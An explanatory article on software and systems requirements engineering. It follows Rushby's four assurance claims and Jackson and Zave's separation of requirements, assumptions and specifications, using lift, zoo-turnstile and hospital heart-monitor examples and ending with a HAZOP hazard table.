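# Requirements, specification and implementation as separate claims: how to establish that a system does what its customer wants

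## The four claims and the words they are stated in

In software and systems engineering, a requirement is a statement of an effect that a customer wants a new system to have on the world. A specification is a statement of how the system must behave, at the points where it touches the world, to produce that effect. An implementation is the working program. To show that the finished system does what the customer wanted, engineers have to compare these three with one another and with the customer's wishes and the facts of the world, which are not documents.

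John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California, divided this work into four claims in summer-school lectures in 2016. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017), the published text of those lectures, describes assurance as the task of finding trustworthy grounds for believing all four. The claims are short, and how much one must show to establish them depends on how one interprets their nouns.

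### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from Michael Jackson, a British software development consultant. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as one of its examples, and a lift is enough to illustrate all the terms.

*Customer intent* is what the people who commission a system want it to achieve, whether or not they have written it down. The owner of an office block who orders a lift, for example, wants her tenants to reach their floors easily. The *world* is the part of reality that the system acts in or depends on. For the lift, Jackson lists the floors, the shaft, the motor and winding gear, the doors, the car, the buttons and indicator lights, and the passengers. The *machine* is the hardware and software that the developers are building, here a computer running a control program.

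Jackson and his collaborator Pamela Zave, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, deliberately chose "machine" over the more common "system". In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) point out that people use "system" for the computer alone, for the computer plus the equipment it is wired to, and for all of that plus the users and their surroundings. Rushby uses "system" to mean the thing under construction, as opposed to the world. The line between the two depends on the job. In Jackson's example, the other programs on the same computer are part of the world for the developers of an operating system's kernel.

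A *requirement* for the lift is that when somebody presses a button, the lift comes to that floor. It doesn't mention motors or software. An *assumption* is a statement about how the world behaves whatever the machine does. Jackson gives two relevant examples. If the motor cuts out while the car is rising, the car halts after another 8 inches. The sensor at each floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it. Other authors call such statements "domain properties" or "domain knowledge". In practice, as van Lamsweerde explains in *From Worlds to Machines*, a customer can negotiate or weaken a requirement, but nobody can negotiate a description of how things are.

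A *specification* is a statement of how the machine must behave at its boundary with the world. It may mention only *shared phenomena*, which are events and states accessible to both the machine and the world. The lift's computer shares the motor switch and the floor sensors with the world, but not the position of the car, which it can only infer. So the specification is roughly: set the motor's polarity to upwards, switch the motor on, wait for the sensor at the requested floor to come on, then switch the motor off. The *implementation* is the program, running on its hardware, that is meant to do this.

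The requirement concerns where the car stops, but the specification doesn't refer to the car's position, so the assumptions have to connect the two. Under these assumptions, a rising car trips the sensor 8.25 inches below the floor and coasts for 8 inches, stopping a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough for passengers to step out.

Many engineers use these words differently. Easterbrook (2004) notes in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, that the 1998 IEEE standard on requirements does not distinguish requirements from specifications. In civil aviation, developers write "low level requirements" that Rushby would call specifications. Anyone judging a justification therefore has to check whether a document describes the world or the machine's boundary, whatever its title.

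### The claims and the chain they form

Rushby words the four claims like this, with the lift added as illustration:

1. "The requirements satisfy the customer's intent." The owner of the office block, if she understood the list of requirements fully, would agree that it is what she wants.
2. "The assumptions correctly describe the world." The car really does halt 8 inches after the motor cuts out.
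3. "The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions." Any machine that works the motor and reads the sensors as specified will bring the car to the floor, provided that the car coasts for 8 inches.
4. "The implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions." The program that the developers installed does switch the motor off when the sensor comes on.

If all four claims are true, the program behaves as specified, that behaviour brings about the required effects because the world is as the developers assumed, and the owner gets the lift she wanted because the requirements express her intent. If any one claim is false, the conclusion no longer follows. If the requirements contain no limit on waiting time, a lift that arrives after twenty minutes meets them but isn't what the owner wanted. If a worn brake lets the car coast for 11 inches, the program behaves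 as specified but passengers face a step of nearly three inches. A specification that names the wrong sensor, or a program with a mistyped floor number, also spoils the result, however carefully the developers interviewed the owner and measured the brake.

The phrase "given the assumptions" is easier to accept in the claim about the specification than in the claim about the implementation. Easterbrook omits it from the implementation claim, which is that the program, running on a particular computer, satisfies its specification. Jackson also wanted programmers to be able to work from the specification without knowing anything further about the environment. Rushby's addition makes sense because he counts bought-in components and other systems as parts of the world. For example, a program that calls somebody else's library meets its specification only on the assumption that the library behaves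 as documented.

Easterbrook's chapter contained all four checks a dozen years before Rushby's lectures, and Easterbrook took the underlying distinctions from Jackson. Van Lamsweerde traces the root idea to a paper that Jackson gave in 1978, but recalls that researchers kept confusing requirements, specifications and domain knowledge until Jackson and his colleagues distinguished them in a series of publications in the 1990s. Zave, in a short history of the collaboration, calls the environment "the only thing" when it comes to requirements. In the extracts from Jackson's 1995 book collected in *Software Requirements & Specifications by Michael Jackson* (Verhoeff, 2003), requirements concern only the environment, programs only the machine, and specifications only what the two share.

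Rushby came to the subject from formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, and had become interested in how much such a proof leaves out. *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (Rushby 2013), a talk given three years before the lectures, describes formal verification as showing that one description of a system satisfies another. He treats three questions as outside its scope: whether the specification is the right one, whether the mathematical model of the code matches what the compiled program does on real hardware, and whether the assumptions describe the environment properly. In the lectures he gives these questions the same standing as the proof. He cites Jackson's 1995 book for the distinction between requirement and specification. Rushby added the idea that assurance has to establish all four claims, and he defined a fault in terms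 of them.

### Why one kind of justification cannot serve all four

The claim about requirements relates a document to a state of mind or to the settled purposes of an institution, and no instrument measures either. According to Rushby, the evidence is largely a record of how the developers elicited the requirements from the customer, and the argument has to show that this process was adequate and that somebody probed the results for errors and oversights. Someone must even decide what the customer's wish is about. Jackson and Zave use the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, and ask whether the requirement concerns the turnstile, the admission of visitors, or the zoo's profits. If it concerns profits, the developers might properly advise selling the land.

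The claim about assumptions relates a document to the world, so observation can provide strong evidence for it. An engineer can stop the lift fifty times and measure how far it coasts, a distance that no proof about the software can supply.

The claim about the specification is that the specification and the assumptions together guarantee the requirements. All three are documents, so checking the claim is a matter of reasoning, and a computer can do part of it if they are written precisely enough. Rushby adds that somebody has to justify trusting the tool and show that the formal text means what people informally take it to mean. Jackson (2006), in slides for a talk, warns that formal reasoning about a world that is not itself formal can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

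The claim about the implementation relates a document to a running program. Rushby's lectures treat this, too, as a relation between documents, since a program is a text, which is true of the source code. But the lift's owner is paying for a computer that switches a motor, and whether it does so correctly also depends on a compiler, an operating system and a circuit board. Rushby's 2013 talk lists all three among the things a proof about source code leaves out. Developers therefore test the program on its hardware as well as reasoning about its text.

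Civil aviation provides some evidence that establishing one claim does not establish another. Under DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software, developers may have to produce evidence for up to 71 objectives, all of which Rushby reads as bearing on the specification and the implementation. By his account in 2017, nobody had traced an aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development done under those guidelines. Some incidents did implicate flawed "requirements" (specifications, in his terms), which engineers assure under a different set of guidelines. In the 2013 talk he had said, more strongly, that every aircraft incident due to software stemmed from flawed requirements and none from an implementation defect. He allowed that other industries might differ, and they may well, since few check code as rigorously as aviation does.

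### Validation and verification

Engineers have long used *validation* to mean checking the claims about requirements and assumptions ("are we building the right system?") and *verification* to mean checking the claims about specification and implementation ("are we building the system right?"). Rushby's 2013 talk has a version for logicians, in which verification means checking whether one truly proved the theorems and validation means checking whether one proved the right theorems.

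Easterbrook distinguishes verification from validation by how objective they are. Given a precise enough specification and full knowledge of the program and its computer, the result of verification should not depend on who carries it out. He holds that validation is always subjective, because two people may disagree about what the customer needs or about whether some property of the domain is true. That seems right for the customer's needs but a little too strong for assumptions about the domain, since two people who disagree about how far a lift car coasts can measure it. They still need judgement to decide whether the measurements covered conditions such as a full car, a worn brake and a cold morning, and whether they have missed any assumption that matters.

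The word "validation" does not always refer to the same check. Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, a talk to systems engineers, defines it as ensuring that a product complies with an original requirement, for example by comparing an online transaction's response with the one people originally expected. If that requirement is written down, the comparison counts as verification under Rushby's division. A report that a system "passed validation" may therefore mean that engineers checked the product against a document without going back to the customer to ask whether the document was right.

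### Assurance cases, faults and failures

Rushby concedes that only an omniscient being could know the four claims to be true. Everyone else has to settle for confidence based on good reasons. An *assurance case* presents those reasons as an organised argument, based on evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. The *claim* might be that the lift program is correct. The *evidence* might include test results, a description of how the engineers chose the tests, and records showing that the version they tested is the one now installed. The *argument* is the explanation of why this evidence is enough. A *defeater* is a reason why a step in the argument might fail. For example, if the tests ran on last month's version of the program, passing them is not enough to show that the installed version is correct.

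Rushby uses *fault* to mean a violation of any of the four claims. This is broader than the everyday "bug", since it includes a false belief about the brake as well as a mistake in the code. A *failure* is an occasion on which the system violates a requirement in use. Every failure is caused by a fault, but a faulty system may never fail. For example, if the car coasts too far only in hard frost, the fault is present all summer but no passenger trips. This is why Rushby can treat confidence that a system has no faults as one factor in the probability that it will fail.

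When the written requirements miss the customer's intent, a system can have a fault and yet, under these definitions, never fail. The lift that takes twenty minutes to arrive has a fault because its requirements are not what the owner wanted. But it violates no written requirement, so the failure log stays empty while she complains. Jackson avoids this problem by referring to the "true requirements", which developers may have identified wrongly. A clean failure record is weak evidence for the first claim unless the record also covers complaints.

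### Ordinary and critical requirements

Some of what a customer wants is left out of the requirements document because nobody thinks to mention it. Rushby's examples are "don't hurt me", "don't violate my privacy" and "don't lose my data". In a system that could do serious harm, developers have to turn such expectations into explicit *critical requirements*, which specify harms the system must not cause. All other requirements are ordinary requirements, which describe what the system is for.

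Customers leave critical requirements unsaid largely because they are not what the system is for. Rushby observes that people ask for a banking system first and then add that it should be secure. The buyer of a lift talks about floors and waiting times, and would think it strange to have to add that the doors should not crush anyone. Critical requirements also tend to be negative, and a list of things that must not happen has no natural end.

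Designers therefore attend to the ordinary requirements first and the critical ones later, which is one way that violations come about. An ordinary requirement may conflict with a critical one, as when the owner wants doors that close fast, or meeting the ordinary requirements may do nothing to secure the critical one. Rushby thinks violations more often arise because a component or a neighbouring system behaves in a way that nobody anticipated, often by failing. The behaviour need not involve computation. For example, one component can overheat the next or strain its power supply. Developers of critical systems therefore search deliberately for *hazards*, the failures and other unforeseen circumstances that could affect the system's ability to meet its critical requirements. The assurance case has to show both that they searched thoroughly and that the design deals with what they found.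 The protection may be separate from the equipment that does the ordinary work, as with the mechanical brake that grips the rails if a lift car starts to fall.

For assurance, all four claims have to be justified for critical requirements as well as ordinary ones. Rushby would extend some of this care to every system, because he thinks the world would be better if all systems were secure. But verification starts from the documents, so it misses any critical requirement that nobody has written down. Only comparing the documents with the customer's intent can reveal the omission.

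## Writing requirements, assumptions and specification as separate documents

Each of the four claims compares two things, which nobody can do while they are mixed together in the text. For example, the plans for a hospital heart monitor might include the sentence "If a patient's heart stops, the buzzer will alert a nurse within twenty seconds." This combines a wish about patients and nurses with a decision to use a buzzer and a belief that nurses will hear it. If an alert comes too late, nobody can tell from the sentence whether to repair the buzzer or change the rota.

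To separate the three documents, developers first draw the boundary between the machine and the world and list the events and states that matter on each side. They then sort their statements into assumptions, which are true whatever the machine does, and requirements, which somebody wants to make true. To get the specification, they rewrite the requirements until they mention only events and states at the boundary. Jackson and Zave worked through the whole procedure on a small example, a coin-operated zoo turnstile. On a real project the steps overlap, and developers return to earlier ones as they learn more.

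### Drawing the boundary and listing the phenomena

The turnstile has a rotating barrier, a coin slot and a lock. When a visitor pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, it turns the rest of the way by itself and nudges the visitor into the zoo. The zoo has already chosen the turnstile, so the job is to program the small computer that controls it. The computer with its program is the machine, and the turnstile and the visitors belong to the world.

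The boundary is seldom so clear at the start. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car's automatic handbrake. The driver might release it by pressing a button or by speaking, or the machine might infer from other signs that she wants to set off. Each option puts different events at the boundary, so engineers have to choose one, and they may move the boundary later. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises developers in its *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook* (2009) to write down a boundary early, even if it is wrong, because they can correct it as they go. Without a written boundary, teams easily write requirements that duplicate or contradict those of the larger system. They may also leave out a requirement because they assume something in the environment takes care of it.

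The handbook's method is to list the quantities that the system monitors and those it controls. The thermostat of an infant incubator monitors the air temperature and the upper and lower limits that a nurse sets. It controls the temperature shown on the display and the command that switches the heater on or off. Even this short list raises questions, such as whether the temperatures are in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The goal is to keep the infant at a safe and comfortable temperature, but the infant's temperature is not on the list because the thermostat measures only the air temperature. Somebody therefore has to state the assumption that air within the chosen range keeps the infant safe, and later justify it.

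For the turnstile, Jackson and Zave list five kinds of event: Push (a visitor pushes the barrier to its intermediate position), Enter (a visitor goes right through), Coin (somebody inserts a valid coin), Lock (the turnstile receives a signal to lock) and Unlock (it receives a signal to unlock). For each kind, they ask whether the environment or the machine controls it, and whether the other can detect it. Visitors control Push and Coin, and the turnstile signals both to the machine. Visitors also control Enter, but no sensor reports it. The machine controls Lock and Unlock.

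Control here means the power to start an event, though the other side may still be able to block it. The machine can't make anybody push the barrier, but it can prevent a push by locking the turnstile. It can neither make anybody insert a coin nor prevent them from doing so. If the machine and the world can both start what looks like the same kind of event, Jackson and Zave divide it into two kinds, so that each has a single controller.

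A machine must detect what kind of event has occurred, not only that one has. If the turnstile sent the same signal for a coin as for a push, the machine could not distinguish between them. A car's camera has a similar limitation, since it delivers pixels and not the label "pedestrian".

Every term on the list needs a *designation*, an informal rule for recognising the thing in the world. Ordinary words are often too loose. Jackson gives the example of "flight" in a system for managing an airline, where it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly one heavily booked shuttle flight at the same time. He recommends choosing only terms that people can apply reliably, here planes, take-offs and landings, and defining the more convenient words from those. A "trip", for example, is a take-off and the next landing of the same plane. For the heart monitor, the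 ward would have to settle whether a heart that quivers without pumping has "stopped", and whether the alert has reached a nurse when she hears the buzzer or when she gets to the bed.

Jackson blames a missing designation for part of what went wrong at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. An indicator on the control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator registered only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. A designation, here a written rule for recognising a shut valve, would have made it harder to overlook that the panel was showing the current instead of the valve's position. One could equally describe the mistake as an unwritten assumption that the valve always follows its magnet. A list of what the panel could detect would have included the current but not the valve's position.

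### Sorting what is true from what is wanted

Jackson and Zave borrow two terms from grammar. A statement in the *indicative* mood describes how things are, and one in the *optative* mood expresses a wish. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for a software course, takes its definitions from a later paper by the same pair. An indicative statement describes the environment "as it would be without or in spite of the machine", and an optative one describes it "as we would like it to be because of the machine".

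We can therefore test a statement by asking whether it would still hold if the machine were switched off or behaving badly. "A visitor cannot enter without first pushing the barrier" is an assumption, because the metalwork makes it true whatever the machine does. "Nobody enters without paying" is a requirement, because anybody could walk through without paying if the machine left the turnstile unlocked.

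The wording of a sentence doesn't reliably show whether it is a requirement or an assumption. "Visitors pay before they enter" reads like a fact but is a requirement, while "A nurse shall be within earshot" reads like a requirement, but a programmer can only assume it. Jackson and Zave therefore put the two kinds of statement in separate descriptions and mark the mood of each description as a whole. They also do this because a working system makes its requirements true. If the mood depended on the verbs, somebody would have to rewrite the requirements once the turnstile was in use.

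According to Jackson, assumptions must describe the world as it will be once the machine is in operation, and people's habits change when they get new equipment. Nurses may look in on patients less often once the ward has a heart monitor, so an assumption based on how often they look in today could be false a month after the monitor arrives.

Statements about people don't fit neatly into either class. Van Lamsweerde gives the example "the driver shall press the acceleration pedal if he/she wants to start". It prescribes what the driver should do, but the machine can't enforce it. He calls such a statement an *expectation* and counts it among the assumptions. He distinguishes expectations from laws of nature, which always hold, and from hypotheses such as "handbrakes are never used below temperatures of –50°", which describe the world but might be false. The distinction matters because people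 may have to act to make an expectation true, for example by writing a procedure and training staff to follow it.

### Turning a requirement into a specification

The zoo has two requirements: nobody should enter without paying, and anybody who has paid should be able to enter. Payments and entries need not alternate, because a teacher may want to put in thirty coins and then send thirty children through. The requirement about paying is therefore only that, at every moment,

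entries ≤ coins

where each word stands for the number of such events so far.

The inequality cannot serve as a specification because it breaks three rules. A specification may mention only shared phenomena, but the machine cannot detect entries. It may constrain only events that the machine controls, and the machine controls neither entries nor coins. Finally, the machine must be able to decide what to do from past events alone, but here it would have to work out before every action whether the inequality would still hold afterwards.

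Jackson and Zave close the gap with facts about the turnstile. Since the machine cannot make visitors insert coins, it has to prevent entries, and the only means it has is the lock. One of the facts is that pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push. At every moment, then,

pushes − 1 ≤ entries ≤ pushes

and if pushes never exceed coins, entries can't exceed them either. So they replace the requirement with

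pushes ≤ coins

which mentions only events that the machine can detect. This is stricter than what the zoo asked for, because it rules out an unpaid push as well as an unpaid entry. But they had no choice. Once a visitor who hasn't paid has pushed the barrier, nothing can stop it from carrying him through, and nothing can make him put in a coin.

The machine does not control pushes, so one more fact has to connect them to the lock. While the turnstile is in its locked state, nobody can push the barrier. Jackson and Zave were sure of this only if the Lock and Unlock signals alternate, starting with Unlock. They did not know what would happen if the machine sent two Lock signals in a row. The turnstile might ignore the second one, or it might jam or break. They therefore made no assumption about that case, and required the machine never to bring it about. The specification that results has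 five parts:

- The machine sends Unlock and Lock signals alternately, starting with Unlock.
- While the lock is on and pushes equal coins, the machine does not unlock.
- While the lock is off and coins exceed pushes, the machine does not lock.
- When the lock is on and coins exceed pushes, the machine unlocks within 250 milliseconds.
- When the lock is off and pushes equal coins, the machine locks within 760 milliseconds.

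The 250-millisecond limit was chosen for the comfort of a visitor who has just paid. The 760-millisecond limit comes from the turnstile's hydraulic damping, which guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. The machine can therefore wait a little before locking. If the next visitor inserts a coin in that time, locking becomes unnecessary and the queue moves more smoothly. A specification that required immediate locking would have kept out non-payers just as well, but without this benefit.

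The requirement about visitors who have paid changed meaning as Jackson and Zave worked towards a specification. No machine can meet it literally, since a police cordon or a slow visitor further up the queue might keep somebody out. The zoo could only have meant that the machine would not keep out a visitor who had paid, and Jackson and Zave could not make that precise until they had described the lock. So a team may have to begin the specification before it can finish the requirements. Jackson and Zave concede that their steps are too informal to prove that the specification and the assumptions together guarantee both requirements.

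Except for the alternation rule, every part of this specification has one of the two forms that Jackson later recommended for statements in a finished specification: whenever some condition is true, either cause an event within a stated time or do not permit the event. In both forms, the condition depends only on the history of shared phenomena.

For some requirements the derivation fails because no fact connects the boundary to what the customer cares about. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. With ordinary buttons and doors, no machine can detect who pressed which button or who has left. The customer must either pay for equipment that can or give up the requirement. It is much cheaper to discover this from the list of phenomena than after the program is finished.

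### Five artifacts and a heart monitor

The turnstile example ends with the specification. *A reference model for requirements and specifications* (2000), by Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Jackson and Zave, also covers the program. Zave describes the paper as a condensed version of the earlier work. The model has five artifacts. W, for world, is the set of assumptions, R the requirements, S the specification and P the program. M is the programming platform, meaning the computer and attached devices on which the program runs. M differs from the "machine" in Jackson's other papers, which is the program and the platform together and corresponds to the implementation in Rushby's claims.

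The model also sorts phenomena into four classes, according to whether the environment or the system controls them and whether the other side can detect them. ("System" here means the machine.)

| Class | Heart monitor | Turnstile |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, hidden from the system | the heartbeat; a nurse noticing the buzzer | a visitor entering |
| Environment, visible to the system | the sound from the patient's chest | a coin; a push |
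| System, visible to the environment | the buzzer | the lock and unlock signals |
| System, hidden from the environment | the program's timer | the program's count of coins |

The classes determine the vocabulary of each document. Requirements and assumptions may refer to anything except what is hidden in the system. The program and the platform may refer to anything except what is hidden in the environment. The specification may refer only to the two visible classes, which the environment and the system share. Anyone can check this by looking at the words a document uses. For example, a specification that contains the word "heartbeat" has an error, because heartbeats belong to neither visible class.

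The heart monitor example comes from the 2000 paper. The times that follow are illustrative and are not based on the paper or on medical practice.

- **Requirement (R):** an alert reaches a nurse within 20 seconds of the patient's heart stopping.
- **Assumptions (W):** when the heart stops, the sound from the chest drops below a certain threshold within 2 seconds and stays there. A nurse notices the buzzer within 10 seconds.
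- **Specification (S):** when the sound has been below the threshold for 5 seconds, the buzzer starts within 1 second and keeps sounding.
- **Program and platform (P and M):** a computer with a microphone and a buzzer runs a program that reads the microphone, operates a timer and switches the buzzer on.

If the assumptions and the specification hold, the alert takes at most 2 + 5 + 1 + 10 = 18 seconds, two seconds under the limit. As with the lift, only the assumptions connect the requirement to the specification.

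### Breaking one claim at a time

Suppose all four claims are true of this monitor and the ward wants only the one requirement met. (A real ward would also want few false alarms.) The hospital has four pieces of evidence: interview records showing that the ward agreed to the requirement, measurements of chest sounds and nurses' response times, the sum that comes to 18 seconds, and tests of the finished monitor against its specification. Each variant below makes one claim false and leaves the other three true.

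The ward also wanted warning of a dangerously fast heartbeat, but nobody mentioned it, so the requirements don't match the customer's intent. When a patient's heart races, the sound from his chest stays well above the threshold and the monitor stays silent, as specified. The measurements are still accurate, the sum still comes to 18, and the monitor still passes its tests, because none of this evidence concerns fast heartbeats. The monitor's failure log also stays empty, like the slow lift's.

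**The night staff are out of earshot.** At two in the morning the buzzer starts on time but sounds in an empty corridor. The ward agreed to the requirement, and it still describes what the ward wants. The sum is still correct, because it shows what happens if a nurse notices the buzzer within 10 seconds. The tests show that the buzzer starts when it should. Only measurements of how nurses respond could reveal the fault, and daytime measurements would miss it.

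**The specification calls for a wait of 10 seconds instead of 5.** The slowest case now takes 2 + 10 + 1 + 10 = 23 seconds, so the specification no longer guarantees the requirement. The interviews and measurements are still sound. The test engineer takes her figures from the specification, checks that the buzzer starts between 10 and 11 seconds after the sound drops, and passes the monitor. A trial on the ward could easily miss the fault too, because a nurse who notices the buzzer within 7 seconds is still in time. Adding up the four numbers reveals the fault, but only if someone has written them all down.

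**Noise resets the program's timer.** Electrical interference inside the monitor occasionally sets the timer back to zero while the patient's chest is silent, and the 5-second count starts again. The ward's requirement and the assumptions about chest sounds and nurses still hold. The calculation is still correct for any machine that meets its specification, but this one doesn't. Finding the fault requires testing the monitor itself near the sort of equipment that causes interference.

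A full rehearsal on the ward, with a simulated patient whose heart stops, might catch the last three of these faults if it took place at night, close to other equipment, and with a nurse who was slow to respond. It would not reveal that the ward wanted warning of a racing heart unless somebody thought to simulate one. And a late alert would not show which document to correct. The faults need different remedies (a new requirement, a louder buzzer or a different rota, a changed number, better shielding), and different people are in charge of each.

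### Statements in the wrong document

Once the boundary is settled, it is obvious which document most statements belong in. Disputes tend to be about people, purchased parts and early decisions.

The programmers treat the nurse as part of the world because they can't program her. A hospital manager may instead regard the nurses as part of the alarm system she is setting up. Jackson and Zave accept both views. They contrast their own approach, in which the environment is fixed, with work by Feather, Fickas and Helm that treats people, hardware and software alike as agents among whom a designer divides responsibilities. For the manager, "a nurse notices the buzzer within 10 seconds" is part of a specification for staff, and she has to show through rosters and drills that they meet it, while for the programmers it is an assumption that somebody has to justify with much the same evidence. The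 danger is that nobody gathers this evidence, because the programmers leave the nurses to the hospital and the hospital believes it has bought a complete alarm system.

Bought-in components raise the same question. Rushby counts them as part of the world, while van Lamsweerde allows the machine to include purchased components as well as sensors, at least early in a project. The choice affects whether a fault lies in the implementation or in an assumption. In the variant with the noisy timer, the microphone was part of the machine, so interference on its cable is a fault in the implementation. If the developers buy the microphone and treat it as part of the world, the boundary moves to the electrical signal it delivers. They must then also assume that the signal follows the sound in the patient's chest, and the same interference makes that assumption false. Jackson and Zave describe a similar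 move for the turnstile. If the delay in the wiring were too long to ignore, they would count the cable as part of the environment, and only what happened at the machine's end of it would be shared. Either boundary is sound, but developers who change from one to the other halfway through a project may find that no document covers the cable.

A common mistake is to write a design decision as a requirement. Suppose the ward had asked that "the buzzer sounds within 8 seconds of the heart stopping". A monitor could meet this requirement without alerting anybody, while a pager that reached the night staff wherever they were would fail it. The usual fix is to ask what effect the customer wants the buzzer to have, and to write that down instead. For displays and controls, the FAA similarly advises defining the information the operator needs and deciding later how to present it.

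Sometimes the customer insists on how the system is built. Jackson's examples of things people call requirements include a rule that the programs must be in Ada, a programming language, and a limit of a quarter of a kilogram on the computer's weight. He excludes both from requirements in his narrow sense, but a developer can't ignore them. It is sensible to list them separately, with the reason for each, so that somebody can later check whether the reason still applies. A design decision that is already final counts instead as a fact about the world. The zoo had bought its turnstile before Jackson and Zave began, so they treated its lock and damping as facts of this kind.

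Writing an assumption as a requirement also does harm. If "a nurse shall be within earshot at all times" is listed as a requirement for the monitor, it goes to programmers who can do nothing about it and testers who have nothing to test, while the person who draws up the rota never sees it. The sentence makes the list look more thorough, but nobody is making it true. Developers also make the reverse mistake of assuming something that the machine could have ensured. For example, they might assume that nobody turns the threshold dial by accident, which is reasonable if the dial is behind a locked cover but rash if it is on the front of the case.

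The last difficulty is that what counts as a requirement or a specification depends on the level at which someone is working. The FAA handbook says that developers of large systems can't usually write all the detailed requirements first. They write general ones, design the next level, and then write more detailed requirements for each component. Suppose the monitor's developers divide their 1 second between the program, which must signal the buzzer unit within 0.2 seconds, and the buzzer unit, which must sound within 0.8 seconds of the signal. The 0.8-second limit is a design detail to the developers but a requirement to the firm that makes the buzzer unit, and for that firm the monitor's program is part of the world. The firm can show that its unit meets this requirement without knowing whether nurses hear it.

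All four claims therefore arise again at each level, but for the buzzer firm the customer's intent is largely a number in somebody else's specification. Checking the requirements against that intent mostly means comparing documents, though it is still worth calling the customer to confirm. Van Lamsweerde recommends linking the levels in a chain of arguments, in which specifications support requirements and those support more general requirements, with the assumptions written beside each step. The chain also helps when something changes. If the firm can supply only a unit that takes 1.5 seconds, the buzzer may start as late as 1.7 seconds after the wait ends, and the monitor no longer meets its specification. But the slowest alert now takes 18.7 seconds, which is still within the ward's limit of 20. Because the numbers are written down at each level, the developers can see that they may relax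 the specification to 2 seconds and still meet the ward's limit.

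## Showing that the requirements match what the customer wants

A proof shows that one statement follows from others. Nobody can prove that a system's requirements match the customer's intent, because the intent is not a statement. The ward that ordered the heart monitor could write down its wishes more fully, but someone would then have to check whether the new document matched what the ward wanted. A signature on the requirements shows only that somebody with authority accepted them, perhaps without picturing how a monitor built to them would behave at night.

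Developers can, however, run many checks for mismatches and keep a record of them. The requirements may omit something the customer wants or include something nobody wants. Two people may understand the same word differently, or two requirements may conflict. Each method is good at exposing some of these errors and poor at exposing others, so anyone judging the evidence has to ask which errors the checks could have exposed.

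### What each kind of evidence can reveal

The basic evidence is a record of elicitation, the work of finding out what the customer wants. A useful record lists whom the developers consulted, what they asked, what answers they got, and which requirement came from which answer. A reviewer can then notice that the developers spoke only to day staff, or that a requirement has no source and may be a programmer's guess. But she can't see what nobody mentioned, and people who know a job well tend to leave out what is most familiar to them. A nurse who silences an alarm every time she turns a patient may not think this worth mentioning. The reviewer also can't tell from the record that the nurse uses "alarm" for anything that beeps while the programmer uses it for one particular signal, because both agreed to the same sentence.

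Prototypes and scenarios give people something to react to, which many find easier than listing their wishes. A prototype may be just a box with a button and a loudspeaker. A scenario is a short story about the system in use. For example, at two in the morning, one nurse is on her break and the other is washing a patient when the heart of the man in bed six stops. Somebody on the ward is likely to object that neither nurse would hear the buzzer. Prototypes and scenarios work less well for anything they leave out. People trying a prototype with a buzzer tend to comment on its tone, but not on whether the ward wants a buzzer at all, and an hour's trial can't reproduce a month of false alarms. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes the "world-as-is", before anyone installs the machine, from the "world-to-be", in which it operates. Users know the first well but have to imagine the second, so they are partly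 predicting when they say what they will want.

Asking why each requirement is there can expose a design decision or a stand-in for what the customer really wants. Van Lamsweerde's example is a requirement that a car's handbrake release whenever the engine speed rises. The reason given is that the speed rises when the driver presses the accelerator, which she does when she wants to set off. The customer therefore wants the brake to release when the driver wants to set off. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioning starts, so a car that met the original wording could release its handbrake when nobody meant to drive. Asking why can also reveal omissions. If the ward says it wants the monitor so that it knows when a patient's heart is in danger, someone may well ask about hearts that beat too fast. But the answers come from the same people as the requirements, and they may make up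 a reason on the spot.

An independent reviewer doesn't share the team's attachment to the text. Rushby warns that people who build assurance cases tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe, and he thinks the best remedy is vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view. The same remedy suits requirements. A cardiologist from another hospital would probably notice that the list omits racing hearts. She is less able to judge what this ward wants, and may describe what her own ward wants instead. A second programmer from the same firm would count as independent but would likely miss the same things as the first.

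If the developers write the requirements in a formal language, a computer can check them for contradictions and gaps. Suppose the ward has asked for an alert whenever a heart stops, and for silence while a nurse is washing a patient. A tool that searches through the combinations would find that these requirements conflict if a heart stops during a wash. The ward must then decide which requirement takes priority, and its decision is new information about what it wants. The tool could also find that a table of heart rates has no entry for a missing reading. It can't detect that the ward cares about something the formal text has no symbol for. A consistent text may also differ from what the ward meant, which is more likely if an AI model drafted it from informal notes.

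### Finding critical requirements with guidewords

These methods all work best when people can recognise what they want once asked. They are weaker for critical requirements, which customers tend to leave unsaid. Hazard analysis instead starts from what could go wrong.

One of the oldest methods is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. A small team that includes designers and users goes through the design one item at a time. They state what the item is meant to do, then use a fixed list of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "late", to think of ways it could depart from that intention. For each departure, they ask what could cause it, what harm could follow, and whether anything already prevents the harm. If nothing does, they record an action, which may be to add a critical requirement.

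Take the output of the heart monitor, the buzzer. It is meant to start within 1 second once the patient's chest has been silent for 5 seconds, and to keep sounding. A team might produce entries like these:

| Guideword | Departure from the intention | Possible harm | Critical requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The heart stops but the buzzer stays silent | Nobody comes | If a monitor can't raise an alert, the ward learns of it within a minute |
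| More | The buzzer sounds several times a night for healthy hearts | Nurses stop hurrying, or switch it off | At most one false alert per bed per week |
| Less | The buzzer sounds briefly and stops | A nurse in the next room misses it | An alert lasts until a nurse reaches the bed |
| As well as | The buzzer at the next bed sounds too | A nurse runs to the wrong patient | Nurses can tell which patient needs help |
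| Other than | The buzzer sounds for a low battery | A nurse mistakes an emergency for a flat battery | Nurses can tell an emergency from an equipment problem |
| Late | The buzzer starts after a minute | Help comes too late | None: the 20-second limit already covers this |

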